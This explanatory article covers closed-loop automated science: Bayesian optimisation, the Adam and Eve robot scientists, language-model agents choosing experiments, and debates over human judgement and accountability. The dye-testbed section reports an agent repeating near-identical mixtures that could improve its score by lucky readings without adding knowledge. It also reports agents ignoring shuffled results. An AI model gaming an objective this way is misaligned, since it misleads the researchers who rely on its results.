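# Bottlenecks in automated science: where closed-loop experiments still need human judgement

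## How a closed experimental loop works

In a closed experimental loop, software chooses one or more experiments, machines carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the software uses those results to choose the next experiments. Chemists and materials scientists run such loops to find better catalysts, formulations and reaction conditions, and biologists run them to engineer proteins and screen drugs. The idea predates the current wave of AI by decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues.

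Some closed experimental loops now run overnight with nobody in the room. Researchers disagree about how much of science these loops can take over and what limits them. That disagreement is easier to follow if you know what happens in a single pass through the loop and what people decided before it started.

### One round, step by step

Qin, Wu and colleagues built about the simplest real loop possible (*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, 2026). A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs, and software tries to match that measurement to a target mixture's.

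People first fix a goal, a set of allowed experiments and a measurement. Here the goal is to reproduce the target's absorbance. The allowed experiments are all combinations of the four liquids that total 250 microlitres. The measurement is absorbance at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres, because the plate reader has filters for those wavelengths. An objective function, the formula that scores each result, combines the squared differences between measured and target absorbance into a single error, which the loop tries to minimise.

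A round begins when the software proposes a mixture. The robot takes a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the four volumes into one well of a plate, and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and down. The plate reader then turns a raw light signal into three absorbance values. The software adds the volumes and absorbance values to its data, refits its model and proposes the next mixture. The physical work takes about four and a half minutes and the computation about sixteen seconds. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one stated goal. Here it consists of forty-eight rounds and lasts about four hours without anyone touching the equipment. Qin and colleagues ran one mixture per round, but many laboratories propose a batch because their machines can process several samples at once.

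Over six campaigns, the error fell from above 1 unit of optical density to about 0.01 on average. For one target, however, two search methods arrived at mixtures that had similar absorbance at the three measured wavelengths but were visibly different in colour. The loop measured only those wavelengths, so it could not detect differences elsewhere in the spectrum.

### Choosing the next experiment

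Software needs a rule for choosing experiments because nobody can run every possible one. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical materials problem has five to fifteen adjustable variables and that one trial can take days to weeks. Five variables with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations.

Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted method, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, a review by Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026). It alternates between two steps. First it fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried experiments and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Then it scores those experiments with an acquisition function and picks the highest-scoring one.

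The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown outcome at every possible setting as a random quantity, and assumes that the outcomes at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a prior mean m(x), the outcome expected at setting x before any data, and a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the outcomes at two settings should resemble each other. A common kernel is

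k(x, x′) = s₀² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two settings, s₀ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is a length scale that controls how fast the resemblance fades. After some experiments with results y, the model predicts the outcome at an untried setting x with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each setting already tried, K is the table of kernel values among the tried settings, τ² is the variance of the measurement noise, I is the identity matrix, and m inside the bracket lists the prior means at the tried settings. The first formula starts from the prior mean and adjusts it according to how far the results differ from their prior means, giving more weight to results from nearby settings. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount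 by which the experiments reduce it. The results y do not appear in the second formula, so with the kernel and noise fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which settings were tried.

One common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

U(x) = μ(x) + β s(x)

A candidate can score well because the model predicts a good result for it (exploitation) or because that prediction is uncertain (exploration). The number β sets the relative weight of the two.

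Take a chemist who wants a high yield and can vary only the temperature. Before any data the model expects 50 per cent everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a length scale of 10 degrees. One experiment, at 80 °C, has given 60 per cent. Leaving out measurement noise, the two formulas reduce to μ = 50 + r(60 − 50) and s = 10√(1 − r²), where r = exp(−d²/200) is the correlation between outcomes d degrees apart. For three candidates and β = 2 this gives:

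| Candidate | r | Mean μ | Standard deviation s | μ + 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 0.88 | 58.8 | 4.70 | 68.2 |
| 90 °C | 0.61 | 56.1 | 7.95 | 72.0 |
| 110 °C | 0.01 | 50.1 | 10.00 | 70.1 |

The software runs 90 °C, although the model predicts a higher yield at 85. With β = 0.5 the scores would be about 61, 60 and 55, and the loop would stay close to the known result at 85 °C. With β = 4 they would be about 78, 88 and 90, and the loop would jump to 110 °C, where the model has almost no information. So the same data and model can lead to any of the three experiments, depending on β, which a person sets either directly or through a schedule for changing it.

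Now suppose the run at 90 °C gives only 52 per cent. Refitted to both results, the model scores 85 °C at 60.1 and 110 °C at 69.0, so the next run is at 110 °C. The poor result at 90 °C has lowered the prediction for 85 °C. It has also cut the standard deviation there from 4.70 to about 1.7, because 85 °C now has data on both sides.

Other acquisition functions strike the balance differently. Expected improvement, for example, scores a candidate by the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Most functions used in practice look only one experiment ahead. Yu and colleagues argue that, because the surrogate is itself an approximation, precise long-range planning often takes more effort than it is worth, except in campaigns limited to a handful of trials.

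In the dye testbed, the Bayesian optimiser used a version of expected improvement and three Gaussian processes, one for each wavelength. It started from 12 random mixtures and chose the remaining 36 itself. It matched the first target to within the plate reader's stated accuracy at round 21 and the second at round 34. It never matched the third, and spent the later rounds in a narrow region of nearly uniform red mixtures. The optimiser is guaranteed to choose a sensible next step only if the surrogate model's kernel and noise assumptions roughly fit the process. Otherwise, the model can mislead the search.

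### Automation, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists

A self-driving laboratory closes the loop by using its own analysis of each result to choose the next experiment. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from high-throughput experimentation, which produces data faster but often relies on people to design all the experiments or fix them at the start of the campaign. For example, a robot that works through a fixed list of 10,000 samples is automated but does not close the loop. Lee and colleagues describe the parts of a self-driving laboratory as automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and manages the data.

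King defines an AI scientist as a system that forms hypotheses, derives testable consequences from them, selects experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses, and revises its beliefs based on the results. A self-driving laboratory doesn't have to do all of this. For example, it can find the best temperature for a reaction without representing why that temperature is best.

King also grades systems by how much people intervene, from level 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to level 5, where a system identifies important problems and invents new methods on its own. At level 3, closed-loop autonomy, people specify the objective, the available actions and the operating limits, and the system runs experiments within them. The dye testbed fits that description. At level 4, people set only a broad domain, high-level goals, resources and review points, and the system formulates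 its own subsidiary questions. King, whose group built two of the best-known early systems, is optimistic about the field but writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. In some fields, practice is well behind the demonstrations. *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale and places most bioprocess automation at levels 1 and 2.

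The levels measure only how independently a system works. A level 3 system can make a more important discovery than a level 5 system, whose work could in principle be trivial or mistaken.

### Adam and Eve

The two systems from King's group show what the loop looks like when it tests explanations and when it searches for good candidates.

Adam, commissioned at the end of 2005, studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for those genes. It started from a logical model of yeast metabolism and listed the reactions whose enzyme had no known gene. It then looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the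 matching yeast gene encodes the enzyme.

Adam used the hypothesis and the metabolic model to predict that a strain lacking the gene would grow differently when a particular nutrient was present. The robot grew strains with and without the gene, each with and without the nutrient, and plate readers recorded how cloudy the cultures became over time. To turn these readings into evidence about the gene, software smoothed the growth curves, extracted quantities such as growth rate and lag time, and tested whether the differences between strains were statistically significant. Adam could set up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days.

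Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The researchers checked three of the conclusions with manual experiments and found supporting evidence for six more in the literature. They also found a mistake. Adam had concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, after assays with 11 nutrients matched its predictions. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, and that role could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model could not represent control by kinases, so its hypotheses could not include this explanation, and more rounds of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene does both jobs.

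Eve searched for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Its experiments used yeast strains in which people had replaced a yeast gene with the equivalent gene from a parasite or from humans. A promising compound slows the growth of the strains with the parasite gene without slowing the strain with the human gene. Eve first screened part of a compound library by brute force, then retested the promising compounds at several doses, and then used a model relating chemical structure to activity to choose further compounds from the library (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*).

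That third mode is closely related to Bayesian optimisation. Eve fitted a regularised linear regression, which is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel and so gives a variance for every prediction. It favoured compounds with high predicted activity and high variance, as the upper confidence bound does. The design called for batches of 64. In a physical test, Eve screened 4,800 compounds and then ran three rounds of 96 selected compounds.

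Eve made its best-known finding without learned selection. It found that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* about 1,000 times more strongly than the human version. It did so by screening every drug in a library of roughly 1,600 approved drugs and confirming the hits, because the researchers considered the library too small for learned selection. The main evidence that learned selection saves money came from a simulation that replayed the recorded results of a full screen. In an example run for *P. vivax*, the cheapest course was to test between a third and a half of the library and stop.

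King treats Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. The two traditions are now mixing, mostly because of language models.

### Language models in the design step

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading their output. Setting up a loop used to require a specialist who could define the search space in code, configure the optimiser and connect it to the instruments. Agents can do much of this work from a written request. Coscientist, an early example from 2023, used GPT-4 with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to plan and run chemistry experiments. A later project connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory for six rounds of protein-synthesis experiments.

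In the most direct arrangement, the agent replaces the acquisition function and picks the experiments itself. Qin and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 5 on the same three dye targets. They called the variables only x and y so that the model could not use what it knew about colour, and gave it the full record of results and a place to run Python code. The agent first tested equal parts of all four liquids, then each liquid alone, and then fitted various curves to the data. It never used the Bayesian optimisation software available to it. It matched the three targets at rounds 10, 23 and 11, while the Bayesian optimiser matched the first two at rounds 21 and 34 and never matched the third.

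The margin is striking, but the comparison rests on only one campaign per target for each method. The Bayesian optimiser had to spend its first 12 rounds on random mixtures, and the agent had already matched two of its three targets by then, so part of the gap reflects the starting design that people chose. Once the agent judged that only measurement noise remained, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures, which could improve the score through a lucky reading. This served the objective as written but added no knowledge about the dyes.

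When the variables have meaningful names, an agent may rely more on its training than on the experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which researchers randomly shuffled the measured outcomes before showing them to agents. The agents performed essentially as well as before, so the results had not been guiding their choices. Adding an explicit acquisition step recovered the lost performance.

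Möller and colleagues therefore keep the Bayesian optimiser and let agents manage it. One agent interprets a goal that the user states in ordinary language, and a second writes a program that runs the repetitive loop without further help from a language model. The first agent takes over again when progress needs interpreting or the campaign needs revising. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which the language model proposes actions or plans, and constraint checkers and experiment controllers verify and execute them.

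In a five-day campaign on a light-driven chemical reaction, this system raised the yield from 30 per cent among its opening experiments to 59 per cent over 23 experiments. An operator supplied the available chemicals, the search space and the stock concentrations, and asked for greener conditions as well as a high yield. The agent selected six deliberately varied starting experiments and wrote its own formula for "green", based on the amounts of catalyst, reagents and light. The operator later asked for yield alone. A technician had to certify the layout of the vials before the chemistry could begin.

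### What people settle before the first round

Williams and colleagues report that people engineered Eve's assays and defined its learning problem, and that this "was the extent of human intellectual effort." Staff also restocked the machine and started some programs by hand between steps. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports that two biologists helped construct Adam's metabolic model and designed the basic format of its experiments, including the growth media and conditions.

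An agent can take over some of these decisions, as the formula for "green" shows, but people still choose the language model, write its instructions and decide which tools and data it may use. The table follows the order of the round and marks the choices made before it starts.

| Point in the round | What people choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which results count as better, and how to score them | Dye testbed: equal weight on the errors at three wavelengths |
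| Allowed experiments | Materials, ranges and limits | Eve: a library of about 14,400 compounds for learned selection |
| Background knowledge | What the system can represent | Adam: metabolic reactions, without control by kinases |
| Description of candidates | The features the model sees | Eve: a checklist of small structural fragments in each molecule |
| Starting data | How many first experiments, and which | Dye testbed: 12 random mixtures for the Bayesian optimiser |
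| Surrogate model | Type of model, kernel and noise assumptions | Dye testbed: three Gaussian processes with the software's default kernel |
| Selection | Acquisition function and batch size | Eve: predicted activity and variance, in batches of 64 |
| Execution | Protocol and equipment | Adam: growth media, conditions and control strains |
| Measurement | Instrument and quantity | Dye testbed: the three filters already in the plate reader |
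| Analysis | How raw signals become numbers | Adam: smoothed growth curves, reduced to growth rate and lag time |
| Update | What a result may change | Adam: links between genes and enzymes in the metabolic model |
| Stopping | Budget and standard of success | Dye testbed: 48 rounds, with a match defined by the reader's stated accuracy |

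## Three views of what limits automated science

The people behind Adam, Eve and the dye testbed made about a dozen kinds of choice before the first round, from the goal to the stopping rule. Researchers agree that people still make such choices, but disagree about why, and about what would have to change before people no longer had to make them.

One camp holds that machines can already perform each part of science and that the remaining work is to engineer those parts into one system. Another holds that physical experiments will limit the speed of research however good the software becomes. A third wants people to keep choosing the problems, judging the results and taking responsibility for the consequences. The camps overlap. For example, Ross King, a leading advocate of automating the whole loop, also thinks that people should set its objectives.

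### The loop can be closed

King argues that machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that the central problem is integrating them. Language models search the literature, write code and propose hypotheses. Formal reasoning systems derive consequences and check them for contradictions. Selection algorithms pick informative experiments, and robots perform most of the routine operations of a chemistry or biology laboratory. If the connection between any of these parts breaks, the system goes back to being a tool for a human scientist.

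King has several reasons to expect that the parts will come together. Science is abstract, like chess and Go, where machines already beat the best players. Its problems are also narrow, so a system that studies an enzyme doesn't need to know about vegetables or politics. Experiments may be noisy or hard to read, but the experimenter doesn't face an opponent who is trying to deceive them, as a rival in business or war might. Finally, no person can keep in mind every dependency in a detailed model of a yeast cell, but thousands of specialised systems could divide the cell between them, with others working on how the pieces interact.

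King wants integration to prevent several kinds of failure. A hypothesis can read well but make no scientific sense. Software can translate a sound experimental design into the wrong instructions for an instrument. A robot can issue the right command and still spill the sample, and a correct statistical test can answer the wrong question. King adds that, for higher levels of autonomy, a system must change how it represents a problem, recognise when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. Calling all of this "integration" stretches the term. Someone who thinks interpretation is the unsolved problem could accept King's whole list without describing it as integration.

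The long-term target is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which grew out of a workshop in London in February 2020. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Kitano (2021) set the goal of building AI scientists by 2050 that make major discoveries with a high degree of autonomy and win a Nobel Prize. The prize is symbolic, and the real aim is a steady flow of discoveries of that quality. To qualify under King's version of the criteria, a system must contribute the decisive idea itself, document how much people helped, and have its results independently replicated, all on more than one problem.

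King writes that progress is "ahead of schedule", which is a judgement about pace, since the target has an end date but no interim goals. One milestone King cites is from mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. King also points out that no proof can show that a mathematical model describes the physical world, so the result is good evidence about machine reasoning but little evidence about experimental discovery.

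Kitano makes a bolder argument, that machines should generate and test as many hypotheses as possible without ranking them by significance, in the expectation that some will turn out to matter. If this works, people may not need to pick good questions at all. Human scientists instead pursue the hypotheses that look most significant, because they want each discovery to count. But the route to a major discovery may run through a series of results that look unimportant, and a search guided by expected significance would stop before reaching the end. Kitano calls this the horizon problem. The discovery of conducting polymers, for example, began when someone in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Kitano treats the mistake as a random step outside the usual search range.

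Kitano rejects the objection that asking the right question matters more than brute force. He says early AI researchers made much the same claim about chess, and that massive computation proved them wrong. He concedes that science differs from chess in three ways: the space of hypotheses has no fixed boundary, the scientific record is often inaccurate, and testing a hypothesis usually takes an experiment. He thinks all three are manageable, at least if the machines start with a limited set of hypotheses, such as those about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. He also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that robots already on the market could automate 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols.

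The chess comparison is weakest on cost, since a chess program can play another million games for the price of electricity. In the polymer story, the film led to further research because Shirakawa noticed it, and an exhaustive search would also need some way to notice such a result. Still, the general idea has supporters outside the laboratory. An article in the news outlet Semafor predicts that discoveries and therapies will come from finding patterns in enormous amounts of biological data, without any human-like understanding of science.

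King concedes that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable", and at recognising when a well-specified problem is the wrong problem. But he calls these advantages "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries", and illustrates this with chess. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, lost to an improved version in 1997, and then promoted a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. The human partners helped while programs had weaknesses, but King argues that as programs improve, the human contribution can become neutral or even harmful.

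Experiments outside chess give this some support. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI was already stronger, human involvement often lowered performance. Losses were most common in decision-making tasks. Choosing a research problem is an unusual decision because feedback may take years, so the result is little more than a reason not to assume that a person in the loop always helps.

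### Physical experiments set the pace

Even if King is right about the components and somebody integrates them, the system would still have to wait for its experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review by Zitnik, Ada Fang and three others, compares biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In those fields, software can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, often immediately. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so a system has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

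The phrase "partly informative" deserves a calculation, because it is easy to overlook next to the delay and the expense. Imagine an assay that gives the right answer four times in five, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After n positive results in a row,

odds after testing = odds before testing × 4ⁿ

A hypothesis from a large automated search might start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. One positive result raises that to about 0.4 per cent. It takes nine positive results in a row to pass 99 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. If one contaminated reagent causes all the errors, repeating the assay adds very little evidence. By contrast, a correctly stated proof has to pass a proof checker only once.

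In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes the argument to its extreme by imagining a world in which AI outperforms people, at lower cost, in almost all the scientific work that needs only a computer. DeBardeleben argues that science would then be limited by the need to select worthwhile questions, get access to the physical world, work out which claims the evidence supports, and exercise accountable authority. Generating hypotheses would cost little compared with running the experiments needed to test them.

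The change is already visible in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that it had run on about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. A public table of record-holding graphs, in a field where computers can check every entry, shows a similar burst. Its log lists 192 replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of its 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that older logs are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was the cause. But the slow work in these fields is now formalising, reviewing and absorbing results. Laboratory science has no equivalent burst, because accelerators have limited beam time, telescopes have fixed schedules, and some missed observations can never be repeated.

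One objection is that capable AI would also make selection and validation easier, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben agrees that an AI system can analyse the existing evidence better than anyone has before, but replies that it cannot use a measurement nobody has made. That reply seems right for physical access but less convincing for selection, where much of the work is weighing information that already exists.

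A more practical objection is that software can replace some experiments. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues accept that laboratory tests are slow, costly and do not scale with computation. They train a language model to reason about biology using "soft verifiers", which are models of biological systems that evaluate its answers in place of laboratory tests. This feedback costs less than laboratory testing, but it is only as good as the biological model. DeBardeleben likewise says that simulation in general can rule out many candidates before they reach an instrument, but depends on past measurements to show where its predictions hold.

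Such models are hard to build in biology. Reis-Filho and Chang describe it as nearly the opposite of a field with good representations, fast feedback and objective evaluators. Researchers observe only part of a biological system's state, its behaviour depends on history and context, and an intervention changes the system the model is meant to predict. An experiment can take years, cost millions of dollars and still give an ambiguous result.

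Kitano and King advocate automation but acknowledge that verification can limit it. Kitano calls the cycle of generating and verifying hypotheses the rate-limiting factor, and King warns that a million agents producing hypotheses could create a verification bottleneck instead of speeding up science. They differ from Zitnik mainly in how much they expect from better robots and better-chosen experiments. Zitnik thinks the loop can be closed by having AI continuously review hypotheses against accumulating results and record which result bears on which hypothesis, while scientists choose the experiments to pursue.

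*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes problems where success is clearly defined but slow to observe from problems where the current evaluator cannot yet assess an idea's value. A drug trial belongs to the first kind, since everyone knows what recovery looks like. A new scientific concept may belong to the second, because its value appears only after other people have built on it. Faster laboratories would help much more with the drug trial than with the concept, so arguments about human judgement concern the second kind of problem.

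### Three meanings of "needs human judgement"

Almost everyone in the field, including the companies that sell automation, says that people remain essential. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that propose biomedical hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament of simulated debates and give a scientist a research proposal. A note at the end of Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), calls the system "a partner in research, not a replacement for scientific or clinical expertise" and makes users responsible for decisions based on its output. The note is partly a description and partly a disclaimer, and it doesn't identify any task that the system could never learn.

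Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) similarly expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability (*Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey published on 4 December). Statements like these conflate three claims that need different kinds of support.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
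| People are needed for now | Current systems lack an ability that people have | A system that reliably shows the ability |
| People are needed in principle | No machine could have the ability or fill the role | A flaw in the argument, or a machine that does it anyway |
| People ought to decide | People should keep the decision even if a machine would make it better | A moral or political argument, but no test of the machine's skill |

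### What current systems lack

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, make the most detailed case that people are needed for now. They start with choosing a problem, which they consider a different kind of task from solving one. Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Software can generate candidate materials to meet almost any stated requirement, but someone still has to judge whether the field's bottleneck is conductivity, stability where the electrolyte touches the electrodes, or the difficulty of mass production. The answer depends on the state of the field, the equipment available and what the world needs from batteries.

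They also worry that AI distorts researchers' choice of problems by drawing them towards those that are easy to measure and rich in data. They cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. AI may not have caused these differences, since scientists who adopt it early may differ in other ways, but the study does show that individual output can rise while a field narrows.

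Another limit is knowledge that never reaches the training data. An experienced chemist may see that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result looks too clean, without being able to explain how. Chemists also know which published recipes need undocumented adjustments. One scientist interviewed in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said that AI could draft small pieces of an experiment but could not plan a whole one, because it lacked information about how the stations in the laboratory connect. A floor plan and some sensors might narrow that gap, but the chemist's ability to spot a suspicious curve would be harder to replace.

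Failed experiments are also missing, because journals rarely publish them. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model then beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds of a particular family. This result supports Bisht and colleagues' complaint about the published record, but it also suggests that human experts can lose their advantage once someone records the failures.

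Bisht and colleagues also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. They think a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded it. Many human experts did reject it for years, before the discovery of quasicrystals won Shechtman a Nobel Prize. This example, too, only partly supports the case for human judgement, because recognition of the discovery depended on one stubborn person with a good instrument and a scientific community that eventually accepted his result.

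Bisht and colleagues say AI scientists are possible. They want simulations that check a model's answers during training, a lasting record of the system's conclusions and the reasons for them, and a public registry of AI-generated hypotheses. They think these changes go beyond larger models and better tools. If they are right, people will be needed until someone redesigns the systems, which might take a few years or much longer.

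### Is anything out of reach in principle?

Many people claim that humans will always be better than machines at some parts of science, but few give an argument for it. One argument comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Bisht and colleagues cite for the view that tacit knowledge can never be fully put into words. If so, a machine can't learn all of it by reading. But apprentices learn it by handling samples and watching things go wrong, and a machine with cameras and robotic arms might do something similar.

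Another argument, made in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), is that theoretical limits make it impossible to eliminate hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce. The paper proposes that the AI system list every assumption the researcher has not stated, and that the researcher approve or reject each one. The system then derives its conclusions in Lean, a programming language in which software can check each logical step. This check guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true, so someone or something still has to judge whether they are. Human researchers also make errors, however, so the argument supports only the need for an independent check, which an experiment can sometimes provide.

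In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that automated science is limited by AI's lack of originality. They think AI is superb at exploring the ideas already latent in existing knowledge, which they call the "adjacent possible", a term borrowed from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. They admit that most published research only explores these ideas too. In their view, human scientists at their best create new spaces of possibility by reframing a problem or seeing that nobody has yet asked the important question. They also say that no language model can replicate the sense of beauty that guides people towards what is true. They state this confidently but offer little argument for it, and elsewhere they concede that none of their categories is permanent.

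*Beyond Fixed Representations* offers a less mystical account of how new concepts survive. Many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that look unpromising by current standards, and the community discovers only later which ideas were fruitful. This is close to Kitano's horizon problem, and both accounts imply that ranking ideas by their expected significance will miss some of the best ones. Kitano proposes having machines search everything. Human science has relied on many people with different tastes, though neither account shows that the variety has to come from people.

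A stronger argument includes the human role in the definition of science. If one aim of science is for people to understand the world, no machine can meet that aim alone, just as nobody can learn French for someone else. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on accepting that aim.

### People ought to decide

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend that aim in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors and less bias, so that their argument still holds when newer models come out.

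Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any scientific question correctly but never explains why. People would and should use its answers, but someone would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers mean for human lives. Nobody would be able to explain why a vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that such a world would have knowledge but lack understanding, which requires a person to grasp for themselves how and why something is so. They value understanding for its own sake, and because a society needs it to govern itself and to notice when the systems it relies on go wrong.

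Heidari and Mohseni cite related worries from other researchers. Messeri and Crockett warn that AI can create illusions of understanding and push a field towards a single method. Evans and Duede observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. On this account, a field can produce more results each year while its members can explain a smaller share of them. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore label a finding "verified" if it has passed a check that the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof, and "understood" if people can also explain, defend and contest it.

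From this they derive a two-part test for delegating a task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand and challenge the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Closed loops can pass this test, because it allows researchers to delegate most of the checking that results reproduce and, depending on the field, much of the work of running experiments.

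The hardest objection is that insisting on human leadership would lead to deaths if automated research could cure a disease years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. When the stakes are exceptional, Heidari and Mohseni would even let a democratic decision suspend the requirement for understanding during the research itself. They admit that explaining results that already work still takes money away from finding new ones.

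Another objection is that a sufficiently good AI would know what people value and could choose the questions for them. Heidari and Mohseni respond by comparing the choice to an election. Even if a machine could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The analogy works well for large priorities, such as which diseases to study. It does not obviously extend to the next pipetting step, and they accept that people can delegate routine choices as long as they set the standards and can reject a proposal. Many of the choices that people make before a campaign, such as how much evidence is enough, fall between those extremes, and these technical decisions can involve value judgements.

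Accountability is a separate reason to keep people in charge. An AI system cannot lose its job or licence, go to prison, or compensate someone it has harmed. King, who is optimistic about the rest of the loop, concludes that responsibility must stay with people and institutions, and calls the selection of objectives "a political and ethical decision". A machine may generate its own questions within a domain, but it should not authorise its own goals. He warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process creates only an illusion of accountability. The approver needs the information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

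Researchers disagree about how often that person should step in. As a starting point, Jimenez and colleagues suggest requiring explicit, logged human authorisation for any physical experiment an AI initiates. Applied to each round, this would have required 48 approvals in the four-hour dye campaign, so the loop would not have run unattended. King thinks approving every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable, and would reserve approval for hazardous or irreversible steps.

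Oversight may also become harder as it becomes more important. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes scientists as principals who underwrite the actions of AI delegates. It notes that this depends on experts who learned their judgement through first-hand work, and that AI may erode those skills. AI may also produce more results than any scientist can review carefully, even within a single field. These practical difficulties don't refute the claim that people ought to decide, but they do mean that people could be formally in charge and still have little control.

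### The factual questions

A working laboratory can provide evidence on the camps' factual disagreements, but no test of a machine can settle who ought to set society's research goals.

Some of the questions concern the machinery: how much of a campaign's time goes on physical processes that better software cannot shorten, whether running many tests in parallel can make up for slow rounds, and whether the system can recover without human help when a robot drops a vial or an instrument drifts. King's position implies that ordinary engineering will reduce the need for such help, while Zitnik's implies that even a loop without faults will advance slowly where its tests are slow and ambiguous.

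The remaining questions concern judgement. It is unclear whether people can write a goal as a formula without the loop finding results that score well but are worth little. It is also unclear whether a system can tell when its software has drawn a conclusion that the instrument's data do not support. Adam's model left out control by kinases, and we do not know how often newer systems detect similar gaps in their own models. We also do not know whether an AI agent will give up its hypothesis when a result conflicts with it or explain the result away. If systems can do these things reliably, the claim that people are needed for now is much weaker.

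A record of what people did during an autonomous campaign can help show what limits automated science. King notes that replacing a reagent bottle is not the same as supplying the decisive idea. If people mostly replaced bottles, that supports the engineers' view, but if they were deciding what the data meant, the loop was less closed than it appeared.

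## What people did in one autonomous campaign

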